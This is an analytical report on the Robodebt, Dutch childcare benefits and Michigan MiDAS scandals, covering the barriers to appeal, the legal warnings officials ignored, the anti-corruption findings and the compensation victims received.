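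The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017. The Royal Commission had too little evidence to infer that the government did this to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was pleased in the end, because leaving the tribunal let him criticise the scheme publicly several months sooner.

### The Netherlands: a court that agreed with the tax authorities

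Dutch parents had to object to the benefits office before they could go to court. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that parents affected by one group investigation had waited far too long for an answer to their objections. Parents also complained that the office had not forwarded documents from their files. Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former national ombudsman, argues that the tax authorities could obstruct access to the courts and create their own legal order.

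Parents who did reach a judge could meet every deadline and still lose because of a small gap in their receipts. From 2011 to October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the tax authorities' reading of the law and upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, reports that most administrative judges in the lower courts saw little room for a milder approach, even when they thought the result was disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line. But the Council of State could overturn their rulings on appeal, so these rulings gave parents little security.

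On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the rule in two judgments. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* that the tax authorities must now act proportionately when they set, reclaim or reduce childcare benefit. A parent with a small gap in their receipts should therefore owe only a small debt.

The court then examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), which draws on a study of its case law and interviews with parents, their lawyers, the tax authorities' representatives and its own judges. It concluded that requiring full repayment had been wrong when parents could account for part of the money, though still appropriate when they could account for none of it. It also found that it should have changed its approach earlier and that the steps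 it took before 2019 had not gone far enough. It apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

The court's explanation is that a strict, uniform reading treated everyone alike and made the law predictable. These are real advantages in a system with hundreds of thousands of claimants, but this reading also prevented judges from reaching a fair result when a parent had made a small mistake. The court also admitted that from about 2015 it had begun to examine government decisions more critically in other fields, including gas extraction, motorway building and housing fines. It did not do so in these childcare cases until 2019. Its explanation is weaker still because it changed the rule without waiting for parliament to amend the law, and could have done so years earlier.

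The court recommended that its judges be more sceptical about whether an authority's information is correct and complete. Where the two sides are as unequal as a parent and the tax authorities, it wants judges to help the citizen, for instance by investigating the facts. The second parliamentary inquiry, whose report the Tweede Kamer (the lower house) published, concluded that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and that the branches of the state had failed to give people adequate legal protection.

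### Michigan: missed deadlines

The Michigan claimants often had good grounds for an appeal but did not know they needed to make one. Teddy Broe, a claimant in the Bauserman case, had collected unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency decided that he had not been eligible, and it later added penalties and interest, bringing the total to more than $8,000. It sent its messages to his online account, which he had stopped using because he was no longer on benefits. He had 30 days to ask for a hearing, but he did not write to the agency until April 2015.

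The agency took Broe's tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. It later reconsidered, and in November 2015, nearly 16 months after the original decision, it ruled in his favour and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court took the claimants' factual allegations as true at that stage of the case, so this account had not been tested at trial. But the agency's reversal is strong evidence that Broe had a good case and that the deadline nearly prevented anyone from considering it.

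Even people who appealed on time could wait months for an answer. The agency passed Grant Bauserman's protest to the state's hearing service, which sent it back. The agency did not clear him until almost ten months after the first notice.

The claimants also argued that Michigan ignored the rules for seizing federal tax refunds. Before a state takes a refund for a fraud debt, federal law requires it to notify the person, allow them 60 days to present evidence, and consider that evidence. According to the complaint, MiDAS allowed neither the 60 days nor any consideration of the evidence. Michigan's auditor general also found the agency's notices inadequate.

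### When is a debt worth contesting?

A simple model helps to explain why people drop a good case. Suppose a person appeals only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the debt, is greater than the cost of appealing:

chance of winning × debt > cost of appealing

Someone with a 60% chance of overturning a $1,200 debt can expect to save $720 by contesting it, before costs (0.6 × $1,200). If finding payslips, making phone calls and taking unpaid time off work costs $800, it makes sense to pay the debt even though it is probably wrong. At the same odds, contesting a $50,000 tax bill saves an expected $30,000, so the taxpayer could spend $10,000 on an accountant and still expect to be $20,000 better off.

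If an appeal costs $800 and has a 60% chance of success, a debt below about $1,333 is not worth contesting. An agency could therefore send any number of wrong demands for smaller amounts and face very few appeals.

People with little money have more reason to fight for $1,200, but they also need to have the $800. Someone with $300 in the bank can't spend $800 now for the chance of avoiding a debt later, particularly if the agency will accept $30 a fortnight. Losing would also leave them with both the debt and the cost of the appeal.

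The model explains only part of what happened in Australia. Robodebt's unlawful debts averaged a little over A$4,000 a person, so an appeal with a 60% chance of winning would be worth about A$2,400. If appealing cost only A$800, many more people should have done it. But people decide based on the chance they think they have. Someone who puts it at 15% values the appeal at about A$600, which is less than the cost, and doesn't appeal.

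The accused could reasonably have expected to lose. In each year from 2020–21 to 2022–23, first-tier review changed only about a quarter of the social security payment decisions that people brought to the tribunal, according to the Administrative Review Council. (The figure rose to 49% in 2023–24, when the tribunal was also deciding cases about another unlawful way of calculating income.) With a one-in-four chance of success, contesting a A$4,000 debt is worth A$1,000 on average, barely more than it costs. People who challenged averaging did far better, but the rulings were private, so others could not learn this from them.

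The model fits Michigan worst. Claimants there did not appeal bills of $10,000 or more, because many learned of the decision only after the deadline had passed. In the Netherlands, parents with incomplete receipts may have judged their chances correctly. Before October 2019 their chances at the highest court were close to zero, and a larger debt or a cheaper procedure would not have changed that.

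When many people face the same error, a court challenge can be worthwhile for the group but not for any one person. If 1,000 people each have a wrong debt of $1,200, the $1.2 million at stake would easily justify spending $100,000 on a test case. But none of them will pay for it, because each has at most $1,200 to gain. The agency loses only $1,200 if it gives in to one person, but could lose the full $1.2 million if a court rules against it in public. Its cheapest course is to concede to the few who appeal and keep collecting from everyone else. Carney calls this "administrative non-acquiescence" and writes that it rewards a few resourceful people at the expense of many vulnerable ones.

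### Administrative burden

Appealing takes time and effort as well as money. In the book *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan distinguish three kinds of cost that people bear when they deal with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out the rules and what they require. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, travel and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control.

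People accused by these systems had to do difficult work under stress to challenge a decision. A Robodebt recipient, for example, had to work out how the department had reached its figure and find old payslips, while feeling accused of cheating. This is harder for a person who is ill, depressed or unused to official forms. In theory, then, two people with the same debt and evidence can make different decisions, and the one in worse circumstances is more likely to pay rather than challenge the debt.

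Herd and Moynihan also argue that burdens are often political choices. Robodebt supports this argument, since staff deliberately left the phone number off the letters to save money. Some burden is reasonable, because an agency has to ask for some evidence before it changes a decision. But it shouldn't make individuals collect evidence that it could get more cheaply by writing to an employer.

The problem continued in Australia after Robodebt. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. In one quarter, it suspended the payments of about 195,000 people, 30% of those it covered, according to a 2025 review that Carney cites. Only about 50 decisions a quarter permanently take away income, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman warned in August 2025 that even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for someone on a payment below the poverty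 line. In a second report that December, the Ombudsman found that people did not know enough about the basis of the decisions or how to question them.

Another obstacle is that suspensions and demerit points do not count as final decisions, so the tribunal can't review them, even if a suspension leaves someone without food money for a week.

Carney also discusses Australia's disability insurance scheme, which has required people to gather medical and other evidence to get a budget for their care. This favoured people who could pay for specialist reports or knew how such systems worked. The scheme is moving to standard assessments that will not rely on these reports. That may reduce the advantage, but it also removes one way for people to show that an assessment is wrong.

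### What legal aid changed

Legal aid can fund test cases that no individual would pay for. Deanna Amato could never have justified paying for a Federal Court case over A$2,754. Victoria Legal Aid brought one for her, and it led the government to stop relying solely on averages, which the 431 tribunal cases had not done.

The difference was partly that the Federal Court sits in public and has more authority. The litigation also forced the government to take the legal question seriously. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government's own counsel had advised by October 2019 that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. But a court case does not always produce a ruling. Madeleine Masterton had sued earlier that year, also with Victoria Legal Aid's help. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with much less to decide.

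No legal aid body had brought such a case in 2016 or 2017. Carney thought in 2018 that legal aid commissions and lawyers who worked for free should have done more, but he also saw why it was difficult. A person normally had to use up the other routes of appeal before going to court, and people who did so mostly won at the tribunal, so they no longer had a debt to challenge. The people who still had one had often never appealed. Many people also had good reasons not to become a public test case, and welfare rights centres risked losing the funding for their everyday casework if they campaigned against the government.

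Most people still had to manage without a lawyer. Among the old tribunal's applicants, those with social security cases were the least likely to have legal representation, according to evidence cited by the Administrative Review Council. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government take account of legal aid's public interest role when it next considered funding. But no realistic budget would have paid for hundreds of thousands of separate appeals, and legal aid helped Robodebt's victims most by getting the rule itself before a court.

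### Why a failing system can look successful

A low appeal rate can also mislead the agency about how often it is wrong. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 5% of the people it wrongly accused appeal, and 30 of those 50 appeals succeed, the agency reverses 0.3% of its decisions. Its managers may infer that the system works, even though the true error rate is 10%.

When an agency measures its errors by counting appeals, making appeals harder lowers the count without reducing the errors. If 1,000 people are wrongly accused and 1% of them appeal instead of 5%, the agency receives 10 appeals instead of 50. To learn its real error rate, an agency has to check decisions that nobody appealed, as Michigan eventually did.

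In Australia, the tribunal rejected the department's averaging in about four of every five cases that depended on it. Since the department used the same method on everyone, it had good reason to suspect that the other debts were wrong too. People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so their success rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for everyone. But it was a better warning than the number of cases the department lost. Those 431 cases amounted to less than 0.1% of the averaged debts, so an official could have presented them as exceptions.

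## Why did the agencies continue after they were warned?

Government lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands told officials in writing that their systems were wrong, and Michigan judges told them in their rulings. The Australian warnings are the best documented and began before Robodebt existed.

### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet submission

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services paid benefits and would run it, while Social Services was responsible for the law. Human Services set out the idea in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle, as LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reported. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised in November that the proposed averaging was not consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of its officials drafted an email objecting that the plan "fundamentally changes the assessment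 of income", but a later version was milder, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

The warning reached ministers. On 16 January the human services minister, Marise Payne, received a brief saying that the law might have to change. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document known as an executive minute, which contained a similar warning and authorised more work on the plan. In one departmental brief, quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, officials estimated the gross savings at A$1.2 billion and acknowledged that the scheme would need new legislation.

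But the submission that Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. It stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed people's earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the fullest account of those five weeks. On 27 February Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging. To support this claim, he deleted the reference to averaging from the draft submission and added the sentence about income assessment.

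By 25 March the two officials had realised that the scheme did use averaging, but they no longer objected, because they had accepted Human Services' argument that it had always averaged incomes as a last resort. Nobody obtained independent legal advice before the submission went to Cabinet. One of the two officials had doubts again in late 2015 and 2016, and asked Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, whether they should warn the minister that legislation might be necessary.

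### Objections from staff and the tax office

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, began warning her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that averaging would create debts people did not owe. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, that Campbell was being "misled" about how staff used averages, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her warning that "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." She resigned that July because she felt she had no other option.

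The tax office also objected. In 2017 one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked Human Services to "cease and desist" from using its data until the department could give assurances about how it was using them. A Human Services official answered this question of legality by saying that the government had ordered measures that relied on data matching and that the work had to continue, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022).

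Employees who speak up may still be mistreated for it. In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that the agency had mistreated her because she took part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the unfinished report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry was probably the best chance to stop Robodebt early, because the Ombudsman could ask to see the legal advice.

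When the Ombudsman asked in February, Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first reply. On 1 March it supplied the advice, along with a new opinion in favour of averaging, and said that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal, which Human Services had since revised. National Anti-Corruption Commission investigators concluded that Wilson knew this explanation was misleading. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that officials had pressured the lawyer who wrote it. It also found that officials had withheld the original instructions to the 2014 lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

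The Ombudsman's April report did not reveal that the scheme was unlawful, and the government later cited the report as independent support. According to LSJ, weaknesses in the Ombudsman's procedures also contributed to the omission.

The Department of Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to work out what was going wrong with the online system. PwC had nearly finished a written report when someone at the department told the firm not to deliver it, though the department still paid the full fee. According to the Royal Commission, the draft showed that the scheme would not produce the promised savings and that a significant percentage of its debts were inaccurate.

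The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report. Kilgour thought it more likely that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had done so without involving Campbell, since Golightly managed the contract and had tried more than once to influence the results. Golightly died before the Royal Commission's hearings, so she could not give her side. Kilgour's conclusion also depends partly on Campbell's sworn denial, although no document contradicts it.

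The investigators agreed that the purpose was to keep the findings from the public. PwC had presented its results to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May 2017, and Kilgour judged the slides as damning as the draft report. But the slides were attached to a Cabinet submission, which made them confidential, whereas a separate report might have leaked or been released under freedom of information law. The minister therefore knew by 22 May at the latest that the system was performing badly, though he did not learn from the slides that it was unlawful.

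### Another warning in 2018

In 2018, Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, asked the chief lawyer at Human Services, Annette Musolino, about the scheme's legality. The Royal Commission accused Musolino of dishonestly overstating the arguments in the scheme's favour. Kilgour concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services draft advice that averaged tax-office income could not by itself support a debt. The department never asked the firm to finalise the advice, and the government kept raising such debts for another 15 months. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law. Social Services had first received similar advice almost five years earlier.

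### What the anti-corruption investigation found

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. It published its findings on 11 March 2026.

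| Person | Position at the time | Royal Commission's allegation | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Let a misleading submission go to Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
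| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet, then blocked legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

Kilgour referred nobody for prosecution. She could compel witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell, for example, admitted to her that he had always known the plan involved averaging and had written the changes that falsely implied otherwise. Without that admission, National Anti-Corruption Commission investigators thought there would be reasonable doubt about his state of mind.

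The four people cleared of corruption may still have done their jobs badly. Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but pointed out that serious maladministration is often not corrupt. She thought even Withnell might have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law, and she was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet.

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees federal officials, had already applied a broader test in a separate inquiry. In September 2024 it found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that the department sought legal advice, and Leon committed 13. The commission did not name the others. The penalties were light, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce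 finds*. Four people who still worked for the government received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands, and there was no framework for punishing those who had left.

### Two views of Scott Morrison

The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison, prime minister from 2018 to 2022, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled", as The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reported. In February 2015 he had signed a document stating that the plan needed legislation. A few weeks later he took a submission to Cabinet stating that it did not, with no explanation for the change. The Commission thought he should obviously have asked why. It relied on the Cabinet Handbook, which expects ministers to take full responsibility for the accuracy of their submissions.

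Kilgour asked a narrower question than the Royal Commission did, whether Morrison was guilty of personal dishonesty or bad faith. A minister can be answerable for a department's mistake without either. This accounts for much of the difference between their findings, but Kilgour also disagreed with the Commission about what a competent minister would have noticed.

She gave several reasons. Departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and later settled their differences, so a minister would not have found a change of position suspicious. The submission was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members relied mainly on the finance department's summaries and on departmental heads' assurances that every issue had been resolved. Kilgour thought that if Morrison had asked, Social Services would have told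 him that it now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful.

The two inquiries also had different evidence about past practice. Morrison testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice, and the Royal Commission called this untrue. Witnesses later told Kilgour that staff had long used averages as a last resort, but only after an officer had searched for better evidence, a step Robodebt omitted.

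Kilgour's reasoning about dishonesty is persuasive. Although she relied heavily on Morrison's testimony about his thinking, every official who gave evidence on the point confirmed that he had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation. Her reasoning is weaker on whether he should have asked. He might well have received a wrong answer, but if he had asked to see the legal advice behind it, he would have found that the only written advice was against the scheme.

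Morrison (2026) argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that officials devised the scheme, that he followed their advice and that the advice was wrong. He adds that implementation began after he left the portfolio. That is true of the mass mailing of letters in 2016, but the pilot began in May 2015 and he was minister until that September.

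### The Palmen memo

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch benefits office, wrote a memo on about 300 parents whom the office had pursued because they used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven. She advised that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman also recommended compensation for parents affected by this investigation.

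Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and the government agreed to compensate these parents only in late 2019. The memo did not become public until 2020, when a parliamentary committee was preparing to question officials, and Palmen testified that November. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

Until October 2019 the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so Dutch officials could reasonably believe that they had to apply it. The Australians lacked this defence. But it is a weak defence against Palmen's criticism of how the office had conducted an investigation, and no court had required the office to treat a whole group of parents as suspects.

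### Michigan's judges and the penalty fund

On 29 April 2014, less than seven months after MiDAS began running, a judge threw out the fraud finding against Robert Kester, the landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job. The judge blamed a "glitch" in the system, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that Kester had committed no fraud.

Government Technology reports that more rulings followed. The agency had kept paying Gregory Saltzman after he failed to register for work, then accused him of fraud for taking the money. In June a judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious ...", because nobody improves their chances of getting benefits by failing to register. In July another judge attributed a false accusation to the system's inability to read information about the case. Yet the agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases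 alone until August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester ruling.

These rulings are good evidence that senior officials should have known about the lost data, but they don't prove that the officials knew. Each ruling concerned one person, and the consultants' reports of 2014 mostly praised the system's efficiency. The judges' complaints about missing records also didn't directly address the rule that treated silence as fraud. The agency has offered little defence, apart from a spokesman's comment in 2017 that most of its leadership had changed since then.

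Critics suspected a financial motive. Michigan's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. The fraud accusations made money for the state, though it later had to refund some of it. But the first figure dates from two years before MiDAS, and the state's auditor had criticised the agency for failing to collect fraud penalties, so part of the growth probably came from enforcing them again. The fund's growth does not show whether anyone kept the system running for the income.

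### Savings, penalties or divided responsibility?

Penalty income might explain, at most, why Michigan continued. The 10% penalty in Australia's Robodebt scheme was small compared with the debts. The Dutch tax authorities had to make fraud detection pay for itself, but that money came mainly from reclaimed benefits rather than penalties.

The promise of savings better explains why the Australian government approved Robodebt. At their earlier pace, staff would have needed 43 years to work through all the possible overpayments. The government could collect the money within a few years only if it stopped investigating and relied on averages, which the lawyers had objected to. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Golightly put unreasonable pressure on her staff to meet the deadline and the projected figures.

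Savings explain less of why officials continued after May 2017, when PwC had shown that the system was failing. By then they had another reason to continue. Every new debt added to what the government would have to refund if it lost in court, and admitting the problem would have exposed the people who had ignored earlier warnings. Stopping the PwC report and replacing the inconvenient legal advice both fit this explanation well.

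Divided responsibility explains how so many officials went along with the scheme without deliberately breaking the law. Human Services' compliance staff knew very little social security law and did not properly involve their own lawyers. Social Services knew the law but relied on what Human Services told it about the scheme. Ministers relied on both departments, and the Ombudsman relied on Social Services for the legal advice. Kilgour thought that competent independent advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have stopped the scheme or forced the government to change the law first.

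Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* adds a political reason. Senior officials on fixed-term contracts have an incentive to please ministers, and ministers can escape blame by saying nobody advised them. The article goes too far in saying Morrison "orchestrated" the scheme, since officials came up with it, but it is right that the arrangement protects both officials and ministers. The code-of-conduct inquiry similarly found that intimidating leaders inside Human Services discouraged staff from raising risks and treated criticism as a delay.

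The most generous version of this explanation, that nobody was responsible for deciding whether Robodebt was lawful, is too generous to Social Services. The department was responsible for the law, and in 2014 it had asked whether the scheme would be lawful and received a clear answer. The judge in the class action leaned towards the generous version in 2021, when he recalled the saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy, but the public did not yet know what Withnell and Wilson had done.

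## What did the people harmed get back?

All three governments refunded money they had wrongly collected, but the compensation they paid beyond that varied enormously:

| | Who qualified | Compensation per person | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, first settlement | People who had paid towards an averaged debt | A$294 on average | September 2022 |
| Australia, second settlement | About 125,000 people who registered | A$1,000, A$1,750 or an individual amount | Late 2026 to mid-2028 |
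| Netherlands | Parents whom the government recognised as victims | €30,000 or more | 19,000 parents by June 2021, last offers planned for the end of 2027 |
| Michigan | About 3,000 people in a class action | About $6,700 on average, before any legal fees | Early 2024 |

### Australia's first settlement

The Australian government made most of its refunds in late 2020, about a year after it stopped relying on averages. The 381,000 people who had paid something got back an average of just under A$2,000 each. In September 2022, the government paid out another A$112 million under the class action settlement. Services Australia calculated each payment much like the interest a person could have earned on the money they had repaid, according to its *Robodebt class action settlement*.

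The A$112 million settlement comes to A$294 each if shared equally among 381,000 people, roughly what A$2,000 would earn in three years at 5% simple interest. It therefore compensated people for going without their money, but not for an eviction or a breakdown the debt had caused. Nobody had to apply, though the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 orders limited payments to people for whom the government had current bank details or somewhere else to send the money.

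Much larger totals appeared in the press. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported a settlement of A$1.2 billion, over ten times the new money. The bigger figure also counted refunds and debts that the government agreed to stop pursuing. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of these amounts:

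| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Unlawful debts collected, then refunded | 751 |
| Unlawful debts never collected | 1,012 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement, including costs | 548.5 |
| Total | 2,423.5 |

The first two rows list money the government had no right to. Only the A$112 million and the second settlement's A$475 million, about a quarter of the total, were meant to compensate people for anything beyond the debt itself.

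### The second settlement

The class members' lawyers agreed to the first settlement before the Royal Commission made thousands of internal documents public. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the Federal Court for permission to appeal against that settlement. They argued that the documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. An official commits misfeasance by exceeding their powers, knowing or not caring that the act is unlawful and will probably harm someone.

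The two sides reached a deal after mediation in July 2025, without the government admitting liability, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. He thought a trial would mostly have been about what individual officials knew. If the claimants had proved their case against the officials, he expected them to have little difficulty making the government pay.

The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. Most people who registered can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Their options depend on what happened to their debt:

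| Class member | Fixed payment | Must prove a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid towards a debt based wholly on averaging, or paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed | A$1,750 | No |
| Paid nothing, or no more than a later recalculation showed they owed | A$1,000 | Yes |
| Had a debt based only on payslips or other information they supplied | None, and no individual claim | – |
| Was close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and became mentally ill as a result | None, individual assessment only | Yes |

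An individual assessment can cover lost income and other financial harm, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. A claim for illness needs supporting material from a doctor, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). One class member objected that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help at the time, so they have no records to prove how ill they were. Beach replied that the administrator would no doubt take a sensible approach to missing documents.

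The people who had supplied payslips also objected to getting nothing from the settlement. Their exclusion makes legal sense, because the department had evidence of what they had really earned, but many had spent hours finding that evidence under threat of a debt.

More people missed out because they did not register. The second settlement, unlike the first, required registration, and about 34% of the class signed up. Beach called this rate "neither impressively high nor troublingly low", and acknowledged that many class members probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The people least able to fight a Robodebt may therefore have been the least likely to claim compensation.

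Those who registered probably received more because many others did not. The lawyers had proposed fixed payments of between A$750 and A$1,750 for the first group in the table and between A$350 and A$1,000 for the second, and the court approved the maximum for both. If all 381,000 people who had paid something had claimed A$1,750, the payments would have totalled A$667 million, far more than the fund contained.

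A litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, helped pay to reopen the case and asked for A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation. Beach allowed it A$35 million. He accepted that the class might have received nothing more without the funder, but Omni Bridgeway had put in only about A$6 million, and many of those costs came after the mediation, when the risk was lower. The funder is appealing, as Caulfield reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). If it wins, the extra money will come out of the funds for individual claims, since the fixed payments are covered either way.

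After the funder takes its A$35 million, about A$440 million is left, or roughly A$3,500 for each person who registered. Most will get less because they have indicated that they want a fixed payment. Any unspent money goes back to the government.

### Have the Australian payments begun?

The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* said only that Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, expected to start paying victims by the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that victims would receive their money before then. On 21 October, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still said the firm expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It is unclear whether anyone had received one by the start of December. Individual payments should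 begin in mid-2028, 12 years after the department began sending letters in bulk.

Parliament passed a law on 17 September exempting the payments from the social security and veterans' income tests, so benefit recipients won't lose income support under those tests for receiving the money, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. The payments still need a separate law to exempt them from income tax, which the government plans to introduce by mid-2027. Benefit recipients must still report their bank balances and other assets, so someone who saves the money may have to declare it.

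### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government has been far more generous to each victim. Its minimum payment of €30,000 is nearly seven times the average annual cut of €4,488 in the childcare cases that the model selected, though many families lost more than one year's benefit.

Officials also assess each parent's case individually. They had finished nearly all of these assessments by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), a government progress report. Parents whose losses were greater can then claim additional damages. They can either tell their story to Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation founded by Princess Laurentien that works out the damage, or list their losses themselves on a government website, MijnHerstel.

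The website can produce an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three months and has a waiting list in some regions. But four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The foundation was handling about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needs to handle at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

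Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 cases (15 months at 675 a month). At 300 a month, SGH would need until the summer of 2029 to clear it. About a thousand parents had signed up with the foundation and heard nothing further. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister whose 2017 memo had recommended compensation, set up a taskforce to speed up the process. In October she told parliament that slow progress on objections to the individual assessments was also endangering the target, according to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

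Some of the delay may come from compensating the wrong people. If NRC is right that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, the ministry paid them at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland reports that NRC spoke to seven sources and saw internal emails and memos. NRC found that senior officials and politicians had ignored several warnings, and that the mistake had delayed help for real victims. The ministry questioned the number but did not explicitly deny any of the findings.

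The government does not plan to reclaim the money or find out how much it paid by mistake. It is right not to reclaim the money, because many parents will have spent it in good faith and the scandal began with sudden demands for repayment. But the government also lets the same parents apply for additional damages while people with much stronger claims are waiting, which is harder to justify.

The Dutch state may soon owe money to more people. On 25 November 2026 The Hague District Court published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The children brought the case themselves, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti. The ruling concerns one family, and the state can appeal. But if higher courts agree, children could claim for their own losses instead of depending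 on what their parents received.

Victims can also get practical help from their local council. A new bill would keep this support available until at least 2030 and give parents who have moved abroad the same terms (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

### Michigan's refunds and the right to sue

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $20.8 million after reviewing its fraud cases. That averages less than $500 per reversed finding, presumably because many of the accused had not yet paid much. The refunds did not return the homes and cars that people had lost to foreclosure and repossession. Some were still failing credit checks years later, as Carr describes.

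To get damages for such losses, the claimants first had to establish that they could sue the state. The agency argued that they could already contest its decisions under the unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in the Bauserman case in July 2022. It held that people can sue the state for damages over a violation of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. A remedy is adequate only if it protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. An appeal about benefits did not meet that standard because the claimants were suing over the state's seizure of their property without a fair hearing.

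Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages, though a court could still order the state to stop violating the constitution. Their view leaves elected politicians in control of public money. But such an order would not have helped Grant Bauserman, because the agency had returned his seized tax refund years before the ruling. The third dissenter, Justice Clement, would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and thought it did not justify damages in this case.

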